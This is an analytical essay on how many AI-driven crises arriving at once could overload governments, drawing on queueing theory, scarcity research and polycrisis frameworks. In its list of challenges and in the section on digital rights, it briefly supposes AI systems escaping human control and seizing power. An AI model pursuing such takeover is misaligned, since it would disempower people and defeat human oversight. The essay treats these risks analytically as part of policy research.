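# Decision-maker bandwidth and interacting crises when many AI-driven challenges arrive together

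## The claim that simultaneity is the main difficulty

Decision bandwidth is the number of consequential decisions that a leader or institution can make well in a given time. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect this limit to matter a great deal within a few years. Rapid progress in AI could bring new weapons, mass unemployment, attempts to seize power and disputes over the legal standing of machines, and largely the same presidents, ministers, officials and company heads would have to deal with all of them. Each problem is hard alone, but the claim is that simultaneity (several challenges needing decisions from the same people in the same period) would be the main difficulty, more than any single problem.

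The expectation rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does most AI research, so that AI and then other technology advance far faster than before. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set out at length what such a period might demand of governments. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI strategy, and think AI could well drive a century of technological progress in ten years.

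### A century in a decade

Their argument starts from a difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model at a given level of skill falls roughly tenfold each year and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. This has little effect on total research effort while AI's share is small. Once the AI contribution matches the human one, which they think is fairly likely within a decade or two, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

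*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* then estimates how much research effort would have to grow to produce a century of progress in a decade. Progress does not rise in proportion to effort, because researchers find the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel hinder one another. In a standard growth model that includes both effects, research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. The paper raises this requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for drug trials, laboratory equipment and other things that more thinking cannot speed up. In its conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort still rises ten-million-fold.

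That is a wide margin, but the figures on either side of it are extrapolations. One input, the growth of computing power in the largest training runs, has a central estimate of 4.5-fold a year and a 90% interval for 2022 to 2024 of 1.5 to 11.8. The extra factor of ten for physical bottlenecks is an assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the century in a decade likely only if nobody agrees to slow down. But even a threefold acceleration would strain institutions that struggle with the present pace, so the worry about bandwidth does not depend on the full figure.

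A grand challenge, in their vocabulary, is a development whose handling strongly affects how well the future goes. They list ten:

- AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and disempower people
- highly destructive technologies, such as engineered pathogens and drone swarms
- concentration of power, for instance through a machine army loyal to one person
- value lock-in, where a regime uses technology to make its values permanent
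- AI agents and digital minds, including what people owe to AI systems that may be conscious
- space governance, meaning who may claim resources beyond Earth
- new competitive pressures that reward recklessness
- epistemic disruption, meaning damage to a society's ability to reason (or gains that it fails to take up)
- abundance, and whether people share it
- unknown unknowns

### Technology speeds up, people do not

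MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to advance much faster while human thought, conversation and learning, as well as institutions with fixed calendars, stay as slow as before. They call this asymmetric acceleration. If every process in history had instead run ten times faster, only the dates would have changed.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates this by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. In another version, technology changes at its actual pace over the century, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

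Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's testimony about one crisis, which nobody can rerun. His comparison isolates the effect of time because it changes only the hours available and keeps the people and the missiles the same, so it isn't evidence about handling several crises at once.

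A less dramatic example from the footnotes may be better. In late 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. One possible reason is a rule that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The vaccine almost certainly had officials' attention, so if the rule caused the delay, a less crowded agenda would not have brought the meeting forward.

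### Speed, load, interaction and correlated arrival

The complaint that everything is happening too fast and all together contains at least four claims, and they call for different remedies.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A decision falls due before anyone can think it through | Preparing in advance; slowing the technology |
| Load | The decisions add up to more than the people in charge can handle, even if each alone would be manageable | More decision-makers; delegation; triage |
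| Interaction | One crisis makes another likelier or worse, or weakens the response to it | Dealing first with the challenge that damages the others |
| Correlated arrival | Challenges appear close together because they share a cause | Acting on the cause |

Load here means the work arriving for decision as a share of what the decision-maker can handle, and triage means deciding which problems get attention first, which wait and which nobody takes up. Load, speed and interaction are separate problems. A president who has twenty minutes to answer one ultimatum, and nothing else to decide, has a speed problem but not a load problem. Fifty complicated files due next year give a minister a load problem even though none of them is urgent. Crises can also interact without requiring quick decisions, as when a pandemic wrecks public finances over several years.

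However, speed does increase the load on decision-makers, because it makes challenges more likely to overlap. Suppose ten challenges arrive at random over a century, and each occupies a government for the calendar year in which it arrives. The chance that any given year contains two or more of them is about 0.4%. If the same ten arrive over a decade and each still takes up a year, the chance rises to about 26%. This toy example assumes that no crisis makes another worse and that nothing causes them to cluster within the decade. A common trigger, such as the release of one much more capable model, would raise the chance further.

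Crises that arrive together do not necessarily share a trigger. In November 2026 Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in quick succession. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) says the outages were probably unconnected, though the vulnerabilities behind them might be connected. A day later *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), also published by the news outlet Axios, described a first true wave of AI's unintended consequences "hitting us at once". Whether the outages shared a cause probably made little difference to the officials on duty that week, but it matters for planning, because a shared cause is a reason to expect another cluster.

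MacAskill and Moorhouse argue mainly that speed is the difficulty. Their abstract describes consequential decisions arriving "in rapid succession", one after another, and they say there will be no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. They address load with the example of the hour and forty minutes, in which capacity falls to a tenth while the work stays the same. They touch on correlated arrival when they say that AI accelerates and reorders challenges that are not themselves about AI.

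*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mostly describes interactions between remedies. For example, merging all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but could also concentrate power. Legal rights for digital beings might give them less reason to seize power, but might also rule out some methods of making them safe. These trade-offs are a reason not to work on one problem in isolation, but they do not show that one unsolved crisis makes the next one worse.

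### Who holds the stronger view

No published work appears to state outright that simultaneity is the main difficulty. Several writers hold parts of it.

MacAskill did not name simultaneity as the main difficulty when he had a good opportunity to do so. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Rob Wiblin asked him whether anything more was going on than fast processes outrunning slow ones. MacAskill replied that this "basically does sum it up", and added only that people do not know it is coming. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), an earlier list of research proposals, comes closer to the idea of overloaded decision-makers, because it lists as a concern a large number of problems emerging at a frightening pace. But one of its proposed remedies is still a speed limit, an international norm that technology and the economy should grow no more than five times faster than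 in 2023.

*Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025), a Canadian paper, gives the plainest statement that AI-driven crises are likely to arrive together because they share a cause. It argues that because every part of life depends on intelligence, the development of human-level AI "will likely cause overlapping crises", including accidents and attacks, geopolitical conflict, job losses, fiscal shocks and public unrest. Some of these would worsen others. Job losses, for example, would reduce income tax revenue just as more people need assistance. Yet the paper describes governing such AI as, at its core, a matter of human coordination and technical competence rather than of managing the overlap. *Three Clocks are Ticking* (The Steady State and Piekney, 2026) describes a convergence without a common cause. It warns that strained military readiness, uncontrolled AI and an unstable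 presidency, each on its own timetable, could reach a crisis point at the same time and test the capacity of American government.

*Chain-reaction chaos threatens to unleash new risks on the world* (VandeHei, 2026), a newspaper-style column, comes closest to making the full claim. VandeHei contrasts the "single-shot crises" of 2008 and 2020 with what he expects before 2028. "The real risk is a chain reaction", he writes, with one shock setting off others faster than people can process, so his main concern is interaction, and speed comes second. He bases this on a week of bad news about cyberattacks and markets and on conversations with chief executives, officials and investors, and he calls it a hunch. The column is evidence of what well-connected people fear, but it provides little evidence about how governments perform.

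The strong claim therefore has to be assembled from parts, and "main" has to be defined. One workable definition is that simultaneity is the main difficulty if most of the failures would disappear were the same challenges, each with the same time limit, spaced out so that decision-makers faced them one at a time.

### Rival accounts

Many people who expect superintelligent AI think alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, outweighs every other challenge. In their view, if alignment fails, humanity permanently loses control and no other challenge matters, and if it succeeds, AI solves everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes for this all-or-nothing view and wrote their paper to argue against it. The view is compatible with many challenges arriving together, but it implies that decision-makers should triage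 severely and that anyone who spreads attention evenly over ten challenges is making a mistake.

One can accept the second half of the view, that aligned AI will handle what is left, without thinking alignment especially hard. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this, and see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technologies that reshape human preferences, which will probably come late. But they argue that someone could use moderately capable AI to take over a country before any superintelligence exists to prevent it. Some deals are also possible only early. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it, but the winner of a race has no reason to offer that deal afterwards.

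Leaders also may not use the help. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects governments to take up AI advice much more slowly than companies, because of procurement rules and concerns about data privacy. Wiblin suggested keeping Congress in session around the clock, with members working in shifts. MacAskill doubted that this would be nearly enough, and agreed that even passing the reform would probably take too long. These are guesses about institutions, and tests of AI as a decision aid can check some of them.

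Others think leaders have the time to act but lack the will. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. This conflicts with the simultaneity claim, which holds that each further crisis reduces leaders' bandwidth. If leaders lack will instead, a crisis supplies it, and a government might act better in a bad year than in a calm one.

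From outside, it can be hard to tell a lack of will from a lack of capacity. Seifert observes in *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency* that decision-makers hear urgent appeals all the time, from thousands of advocates for dozens of causes, and that their priorities come from two to five close confidants, or perhaps a team of 15 to 50. An advocate who gets nowhere in such an office will report a lack of will, when the cause may be that the office cannot take on another emergency.

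### Evidence that could tell them apart

The accounts make different predictions about existing cases. If load is the trouble, decision-makers should handle a given problem worse when they also face unrelated problems, even if its deadline is unchanged, and better when someone else takes the unrelated problems over. If speed is the trouble, they should also handle lone emergencies badly, and taking other problems away should help little. If will is lacking, they should neglect problems in quiet years and act after a shock. Showing that crises interact requires evidence that one affected another, since two crises in the same year may be unrelated. Political history is mostly unable to settle whether misalignment outweighs everything else, because that depends on technical facts about AI and on which challenge comes first.

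Mathematical models can show how delay and error grow as a decision-maker nears capacity, or how failures spread between linked systems, but only under the assumptions their builders choose. Decades of records on what governments discuss can reveal crowding out, the loss of attention to one problem because another takes it, but they don't measure the quality of decisions. Political scientists of the 1970s predicted that demands on democratic governments would outrun their capacity, and the failure of that prediction is a reason to be cautious about similar ones now. Official inquiries give the most detailed view of who knew what and what else they were dealing with, but governments usually commission them after disasters and seldom after successes.

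The overlapping shocks of 2020 to 2023 are the closest precedent, but the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and inflation hit most countries together, leaving few unaffected countries to compare them with. Surveys and experiments test whether the public tires of repeated emergencies. Comparisons of war cabinets, task forces and dispersed authority help show whether reorganisation can reduce the load on decision-makers, and experiments with AI advisers help show whether software can. The record of AI policy in 2025 and 2026 is the most direct evidence, but it covers the shortest period.

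## Mathematical models of a decision-maker near capacity

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon pointed out that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention," he wrote, in an essay that Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015) quotes in context. A minister who reads one more briefing has less time for other files. The political scientist Bryan Jones extended the point to governments in 1999. In a passage that Milan quotes in *Bounded rationality and policy agendas*, Jones argued that if individuals have limited attention, organisations must too, and that the agenda of any policy-making body has a bottleneck.

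Queueing theory, the branch of probability that engineers use for runways and telephone lines, attaches numbers to the bottleneck. In the simplest model, a single leader takes matters one at a time in order of arrival. On average λ matters arrive each week, at random moments, and the leader can decide μ of them. Most take little time and a few take a lot. The mean time from arrival to decision is then

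1/(μ − λ).

A leader who can decide ten matters a week and receives eight will take half a week on average to settle each one. If 9.5 arrive each week, the average rises to two weeks, and at 9.9 it reaches ten weeks, so increasing the workload by less than a quarter makes the delay twenty times as long.

Queues form because matters arrive at irregular intervals and take varying amounts of time. If they arrived at exact intervals and each took exactly a tenth of a week, no queue would form even at 99% load. But a leader can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one, and can clear the backlog only with spare capacity, which is a fifth of the week at 80% load and a hundredth at 99%.

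In *Queueing Systems*, an MIT lecture, Odoni (2006) calculates the same effect for a runway that can handle 48 takeoffs and landings an hour. When 30 aircraft an hour want to use it, 1% more traffic raises the average wait from 69 to 71 seconds. At 45 an hour, 1% more traffic raises it from 625 to 743 seconds.

### What triage does to slow matters

No real leader works in order of arrival. Suppose instead that urgent matters always go first, though the leader finishes whatever is already on the desk before turning to them. Write ρ for the total load and ρ₁ for the part of it that comes from urgent work. The average wait before the leader starts on a matter is

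- urgent matters: W₀/(1 − ρ₁)
- slow matters: W₀/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

W₀ is the average time the leader still needs to finish the current matter when a new one arrives, and in this model it equals ρ/μ. A slow matter waits for everything already in line. Its formula has a second factor because it also waits for every urgent matter that arrives in the meantime.

The table keeps μ at ten a week and slow work at 30% of capacity, and raises only the urgent work.

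| Urgent work, share of capacity | Total load | Wait with no triage | Urgent matters wait | Slow matters wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 0.9 weeks | 0.23 weeks | 2.25 weeks |
| 69% | 99% | 9.9 weeks | 0.32 weeks | 32 weeks |
| 80% | 110% | grows without limit | 0.5 weeks | grows without limit |

The second row has less than one more urgent matter arriving per week than the first. The wait for urgent matters rises from about a day and a half to just over two days, so anyone who judged the office by how it handles emergencies would conclude that it was coping. Meanwhile, the average wait for a slow matter rises from two weeks to more than seven months. In the last row, the office still answers emergencies within half a week, but it gets through only two of the three slow matters that arrive each week, so after a year 52 are outstanding. The problem gets worse with more than two classes.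 Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Queue with priorities* notes that once the higher classes fill the server's time, the lowest classes have no chance of being served.

This is crowding out, and it can happen without anyone misjudging anything. It matters for slow threats, which have no immediate deadline, because handling problems in order of deadline automatically puts them last.

Triage of this kind also doesn't create capacity. Under a conservation law that *Queue with priorities* credits to Leonard Kleinrock, the average waits of the classes, each weighted by its share of the load, add up to the same total whatever the order of service. In the first row, urgent matters each wait about two-thirds of a week less, and slow ones, which are half as numerous, each wait longer by twice that amount.

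The order still affects the total harm, because a week's delay does more harm in some matters than in others. Odoni gives the rule for minimising that total, which is to divide the harm from each week of delay by the time the matter takes to decide, and start with the highest ratio. A matter that does 10 units of harm a week and needs half a day (ratio 20) should go ahead of one that does 30 and needs two days (ratio 15). Deadlines don't enter into the rule, so a slow threat could come first if it needed only an afternoon, although one that needed a month of study would usually come later. The rule assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate while a matter waits, which is a poor description of a pandemic that might start next year.

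Engineers use the word "starvation" for when the lowest-priority class of matters waits indefinitely, and they have known ways to protect against it. An office can guarantee each class a turn even when other classes are saturated, or it can raise a matter's priority the longer it waits. Both methods make urgent matters wait longer.

People seem to work through lists roughly in order of priority. To explain why most emails get quick answers and a few wait extremely long, the physicist Albert-László Barabási modeled a person who usually takes the highest-priority task from a fixed list. As *Numerical study on the deadline-concerning priority queuing model* (2021) recounts, the low-priority tasks account for the long waits.

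### Clustered arrivals

The figures so far assume that matters arrive independently. An approximation by the mathematician John Kingman relaxes this:

wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × 1/μ

Here cₐ² measures how irregular the arrivals are (the variance of the gaps between them, divided by the square of the average gap), and cₛ² does the same for the time each matter takes. Both equal 1 in the simple model. If cₐ² rises to 9, with long quiet spells between bursts, the average wait at 90% load goes from 0.9 weeks to 4.5, even though the leader receives no more work over the year. To get the wait back to 0.9 weeks, the load would have to fall to about 64%, so an office that expects bursts needs much more slack than one with the same average workload arriving more evenly.

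Kingman's formula treats the gaps between arrivals as independent, which isn't quite right when a common trigger releases several problems together. A model with batch arrivals fits that case better. If matters come in batches of b, the average time to a decision is (b + 1)/2 times what it would be if they came singly. For example, if nine matters land together about once a week on a leader who can decide ten a week, the average time to a decision is five weeks, compared with one week if the same nine arrived separately.

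This result is the closest the mathematics comes to supporting the strong claim about simultaneity. Spreading the matters out removes four-fifths of the delay, even though none of them makes another harder and the total work is unchanged. The formula leaves out how waiting affects a crisis, so it doesn't show whether failures would fall too.

### Does the leader slow down?

All these models hold μ fixed. If people decide more slowly or worse when they are overloaded, the true curve is steeper.

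Psychologists have measured the effect of one possible cause, switching between tasks. In the standard experiment, volunteers alternate between simple jobs such as sorting digits into odd and even and letters into vowels and consonants. *Preview position versus length* explains that people are slower and often less accurate just after a switch. *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?* notes that part of this effect often remains even when they have plenty of time to prepare. The effect is robust but tiny. In one experiment in *Practice and Preparation Time Facilitate System-Switching in Perceptual Categorization*, the delay averaged 168 milliseconds, so a minister who switched a hundred times a day would lose about 17 seconds. A minister probably loses more time reading back into a complicated file, which these experiments don't measure.

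A study of Italian judges comes much closer. In *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*, Coviello, Ichino and Persico (2015) compared judges with the same workload and found that those who kept more trials open at once took longer to finish their cases. An earlier version, *Don't Spread Yourself Too Thin*, reports that a lottery assigns the cases, which lets the researchers separate the effect of working on many cases at once from differences in ability or effort.

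If a judge has ten files that each need one day and completes them one at a time, the average file is finished after 5.5 days. If the judge instead does a tenth of each file every day, the average is 9.55 days, and no file is finished earlier. People may work this way because of outside pressure. *Time Allocation and Task Juggling* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2014) models a worker whose clients each lobby to have their own project moved forward, so too many projects are open at once. Ministers face similar lobbying from many people.

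*When to Use Speedup* (Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar, 2014) shows that working faster to clear a backlog may make it worse, because rushed work comes back to be redone. Suppose a leader who receives nine new matters a week speeds up from ten decisions a week to twelve. The gain disappears if one decision in six comes back, and if one in four does, the leader is at 100% load and the queue never settles.

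Care also declines under load, because time spent checking one item delays everything else in the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models reviewers who check AI-written drafts, though the argument does not depend on who wrote them. The best policy in the model is to check only the drafts whose chance of error exceeds a threshold, which rises with congestion. In a worked example, a shift towards riskier drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so a reviewer who would have checked a draft with a 25% chance of error now lets it through unread. This result is derived from the model rather than observed in real reviewers, but it shows how load can lead to bad decisions, which the waiting-time formulas do not.

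### The scarcity experiments

In the best-known claim about overloaded minds, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argued that scarcity of any kind reduces mental bandwidth and makes people "tunnel" on the pressing problem and neglect other problems. If that were right, a shortage of time should affect a president much as a shortage of money affects a poor household.

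Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, asked about a hundred shoppers at a New Jersey mall to think about a car repair and similar expenses, then gave them reasoning puzzles and a test of self-control. When the repair was $150, richer and poorer shoppers scored alike. When it was $1,500, the poorer shoppers did much worse, by about 0.9 standard deviations, while the richer shoppers' scores did not change. The researchers also tested 464 sugarcane farmers in India before harvest, when money was short, and again afterward. The farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of ten puzzles before harvest and 5.45 after. The paper does not attribute this difference to nutrition, work effort or stress.

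Studies in this literature have replicated poorly. A central 2012 paper by Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir reported in its first experiment that scarcity tires people for later tasks. FORRT's *Some Consequences of Having Too Little*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts. One failed, and in the other the original team found no such effect, with results in the opposite direction. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, repeated 20 scarcity studies online with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Four again gave significant results, three of them about financial or consumer choices made under a financial constraint. The audit found that scarcity had minimal influence on cognitive ability, but it did not retest the farmers. The original researchers objected to the audit in a published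 reply, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023).

The evidence for tunnelling has held up no better. It came mainly from a game in which "poor" players had three shots per level and "rich" players had fifteen. The poor borrowed more shots at a ruinous interest rate, supposedly because they neglected the repayment. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that poor players had the chance to borrow on 45% of levels and rich players on only 2%. When they could borrow, rich players always did, while poor players did so 69% of the time. In a new experiment that gave both groups equal chances to buy insurance, poor players bought as much worthwhile insurance as rich players and less of the bad kind.

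Newer findings are mixed. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* reports that thoughts of urgent expenses lowered reasoning scores from 61.5% to 54.6% in Yunnan but had no effect in Shaanxi. *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance* reports no effect in a large sample. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that busy leaders think less clearly. The priority queue model doesn't depend on that assumption, because the order of service is enough to explain why slow matters are neglected, much as the structure of the game explained the borrowing.

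### Where a cabinet differs from a queue

The formulas give long-run averages, and a crisis may end before the queue reaches them. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) gives the expression 1/(μ(1 − √ρ)²) for the point beyond which very long waits become rare in one priority model. The same expression is roughly the time a simple queue takes to settle down to its average. For a leader with μ of ten, that time is nine weeks at 80% load, 38 weeks at 90% and 76 years at 99%. No government would stay in office long enough to reach the state that the ten-week and 32-week figures describe.

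Simple counting is a better way to model a surge. If 15 matters a week arrive for ten weeks and the leader decides ten a week, 50 are left over. When arrivals fall back to eight a week, clearing the backlog takes another 25 weeks. This result doesn't depend on any assumption about randomness, and it means that a government can still be overloaded almost half a year after the emergency has passed.

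Crises can also grow while they wait. Dong, Görgülü and Sarhangian (2025), in *Multiclass Queue Scheduling Under Slowdown*, observe that in many services, especially healthcare, people who wait longer need more work when their turn comes. Suppose each week of waiting adds 10% to the work a matter needs. A leader at 80% load can keep up as long as waits stay under two and a half weeks. Beyond that, new matters bring in more work than the leader can do, so the backlog grows, which lengthens waits and adds still more work. At 95% load the limit is about half a week, which is shorter than the ordinary wait at that load. Escalation can therefore make the backlog grow without limit at loads where waits would otherwise be long but stable.

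Other matters lapse, as when a vote takes place without the government's position or a company collapses before anyone agrees on a rescue. Lapses keep the queue finite even when arrivals exceed capacity, but a leader who can decide ten matters a week and receives twelve will still leave at least two undecided each week. Statistics on delay will miss this overload because it takes the form of decisions that nobody made.

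The most serious objection is that leaders can drop matters or hand them to somebody else. Cutting arrivals by 4%, from 9.9 to 9.5 a week, reduces the average time to a decision from ten weeks to two. At the original arrival rate, making eleven decisions a week instead of ten would reduce it to under one week, if quality holds. On this model, lasting overload therefore requires some reason why leaders can't give up even a small part of their load. Possible reasons are that choosing what to drop takes attention and that some decisions legally or politically belong to one person. How much delegation achieves in practice is a question for the comparison of war cabinets and task forces. The queueing formula doesn't include these reasons, so a version of the simultaneity claim that rests on the formula alone is too weak.

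Nobody has measured μ for a cabinet, and the unit isn't obvious, since decisions range from signing a routine document to going to war. The waits in weeks are therefore illustrations. The comparisons are more reliable. Delay grows faster than load, work that arrives in bursts causes more delay than the same work spread out, and prompt handling of emergencies is weak evidence that an office has spare capacity.

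The last of these could be used to measure an office's load. In the two-class model, the average wait for slow matters divided by the average wait for urgent ones equals 1/(1 − ρ), whatever the value of μ. If slow matters wait ten times as long as urgent ones, the office is at 90% load. A government could estimate this from the dates on its own paperwork, though the estimate would be rough because real offices don't follow strict priority.

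## Models of how crises worsen one another

In the queueing models, a crisis could grow while it waited, but it never made a different crisis more likely or harder to handle. Research on "polycrisis" covers these interactions. A polycrisis is a set of causally linked crises in several systems, whose joint harm differs from the sum of their separate harms. Unrelated disasters don't qualify, even if they happen in the same month.

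*Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis* (Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon, 2024) explains a framework for tracing the links between crises. The guide, written for the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, summarises a longer journal article that Lawrence and Homer-Dixon published with four other researchers the same year.

### Slow stresses and fast triggers

In this framework, a stress is a slow process that weakens a system over years or decades, such as climate heating or growing inequality. A trigger is an event that takes seconds to weeks, such as an assassination, a large bankruptcy or a storm. A crisis begins when a trigger pushes a weakened system out of its normal range of behaviour and many people come to harm. For example, a lightning strike (the trigger) starts a forest fire after months of drought (the stress), when the same strike in a wet summer might have burned only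 one tree.

Lawrence and colleagues advise governments to address stresses, because triggers are plentiful and nobody can predict where the next one will occur. In 2023, during Canada's worst wildfire season on record, several leaders blamed lightning and unattended campfires. Both start fires every year, so they don't explain why the 2023 fires were so destructive.

The advice is hard to follow for an office that works like the priority queue, because a stress has no deadline and so comes last. The neglected stress makes it easier for the next trigger to cause an emergency, which uses up more of the office's time. If this happens in practice, crowding out is one of the ways crises cause further crises.

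A single stress can contribute to crises in several systems. An ageing population, for example, increases the demand for health care and shrinks the workforce whose taxes pay for it, which weakens both hospitals and public finances. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system sets off a crisis in another, as when a jump in oil prices stops farmers from planting or harvesting and causes a food shortage. In a feedback loop, a crisis has effects that make it worse, as when a pandemic exhausts hospital staff and the weakened hospitals worsen the pandemic.

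A feedback does not have to run out of control. Suppose each unit of harm in system A causes g units in system B, and each unit in B causes h units back in A. An initial shock of one unit to A then adds up to

1/(1 − gh)

units, as long as gh is below 1. If g and h are both 0.5, the feedback increases the harm in A by a third. If both are 0.9, the harm is more than five times the original shock. Once gh reaches 1, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. A diagram of the loop would look the same in all three cases, with one arrow from A to B and another from B to A.

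### A map of AI-driven challenges

Most AI-driven challenges have not happened yet, so the links between them have to come from argument. The table gives some plausible ones.

| Failure | Responses it would weaken | How |
|---|---|---|
| One person or group holds most of the power | Almost all | Nobody can overrule a mistake or try a different policy |
| People can no longer tell what is true | Almost all | Slower detection, less agreement, less trust |
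| A highly destructive attack succeeds | Preventing concentration of power; anything that needs public money | Emergency powers; damage to the economy |
| Many people lose their jobs and get little support | Keeping public knowledge sound; anything that needs public money | Resentment of institutions; lower tax revenue |
| Developers race one another | Controlling AI systems; preventing attacks | Less testing before release |

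Loss of control over AI is missing from the first column because a complete takeover would end the human response altogether.

Lawrence and colleagues call the elements with the most outgoing arrows "influential" and suggest looking there for places to intervene. Among AI-driven challenges, these are the upstream ones, which weaken the response to most others if handled badly. Concentrated power and degraded public knowledge are the clearest candidates.

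### How concentrated power lets other errors stand

Even dictators depend on other people today. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can stall or leak. If AI systems that obey one leader take over those jobs, the leader no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Courts and legislatures then lose their power, because nobody will enforce a decision against the leader. Rival parties and companies survive only with the leader's permission, so they have good reason not to propose alternatives.

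Suppose this leader wrongly believes a new AI system is safe enough to control weapons. In a country with working checks, an outside tester could publish evidence of the fault, the legislature could refuse to fund the system, or a competitor could offer a safer one. If each check stops half of serious errors, independently of the others, one error in eight gets through, whereas every error gets through without them. These figures are invented, and the true benefit is probably smaller because real checks miss some of the same errors. But the same checks also apply to decisions about pathogens, the treatment of digital minds and claims to resources in space, so losing them would affect many challenges.

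Concentrated power would make errors harder to reverse. It would also make them harder to notice, because people whose positions depend on one leader have a reason to hide bad news from that leader.

An able leader with few checks on their power might handle a fast emergency better than a divided government, because checks take time and can block good decisions along with bad ones. A single authority also wouldn't need a treaty to stop a race between developers. The argument that concentrated power is an upstream danger is strongest for errors that do lasting damage, because a check has to work before the decision takes effect.

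### How degraded knowledge affects every response

Almost any response to a danger requires the same steps. Somebody must detect the danger, enough decision-makers must agree on what it is and what to do, and the people affected must trust the instructions.

When an engineered pathogen starts to spread, health officials must tell the first reports from a few doctors apart from a flood of convincing fabrications. Ministers must then agree that an outbreak is under way while fluent AI-written arguments for the opposite view circulate among their supporters. Finally, the public must believe that a treatment works. If, to use invented numbers, each step independently succeeds with probability 0.95, the whole response succeeds about 86% of the time. If degraded knowledge lowers each probability to 0.8, the figure drops to 51%. Moderate damage at each step can therefore greatly reduce the chance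 that the whole response succeeds, and the same is true of responses to a cyberattack or a banking panic.

This can happen even when people don't believe falsehoods. Someone who has learned that any video may be fake can reasonably start to ignore all videos, including true warnings. Better fact-checking helps only if people trust the fact-checkers.

AI could also improve public knowledge by making arguments easier to check and forecasts more accurate. The arrows would stay in place, but their effects would be good, because better public knowledge would help with nearly every other challenge. This is a reason to work on public knowledge early, even for someone who doubts that AI will damage it severely.

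The two upstream failures can also make each other worse. A leader without rivals can control what people hear, and people who can't agree on the facts will find it harder to unite against a leader who is seizing power.

### Links through the response

Some crises with no direct connection still interact because the same people deal with them. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of an international security crisis that worsens the climate crisis by taking attention and resources away from it.

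In the simplest case, one crisis worsens another by taking up staff that both need. A government might have 60 specialists who can assess advanced AI systems, with 30 of them due to spend ten weeks reviewing a tool for designing biological molecules. If a major cyberattack then took up 40 of the 60, the remaining 20 would need 15 weeks to finish the review. The cyberattack would have prolonged exposure to a biological danger, although neither danger caused the other.

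A government can borrow to pay for two emergencies in the same year, but the debt makes the next emergency harder to finance, even if it comes much later. Political capital, meaning the willingness of voters, legislators and allies to accept something costly, is less predictable than money. A leader may use it up on one unpopular measure, but a visible success can restore it.

Some of these links depend more than others on crises arriving at the same time. If the cyberattack and the biological review came two years apart, the same specialists could work on both. But spacing the crises out would not restore courts that had lost their authority or trust that had collapsed. Lasting failures like these would harm the response to ten challenges even if they arrived one by one, so they are evidence that interactions between crises matter, but not that simultaneity is the main difficulty. The links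 through shared staff do support that view, but they are also the easiest to weaken, for instance by training more specialists beforehand.

### Links that help and links that conflict

A map of how crises affect one another would be misleading if it showed only harmful links. Legal rights might give digital minds less reason to seize power, but might also let them own property and hold political influence, which would strengthen their position if they did try to take over. So there is no agreement on whether digital rights would raise or lower the risk of takeover. The effect probably depends on which rights people grant and on whether the systems already have goals that conflict with human ones.

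Surveillance is a similar case. A government that can watch everyone has a better chance of catching someone who is building a biological weapon, and also of finding its own critics. A map of how the challenges affect one another helps most in cases like this, because an official responsible only for biosecurity would see the benefit and could easily miss the harm, which falls under a different challenge.

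### A worked example of joint failure

In another example with invented numbers, a society faces four challenges and normally handles each with probability 0.9. An upstream failure, such as the collapse of public trust, has probability 0.2 and lowers the probability of handling each challenge to 0.6. The average probability of handling each challenge is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

The table compares this society with one where the four challenges are independent and have the same average, and with one where the upstream failure cannot happen.

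| Case | Chance of handling each | All four go well | Three or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible upstream failure | 0.84 on average | 55.1% | 3.9% |
| Independent, same average | 0.84 | 49.8% | 1.4% |
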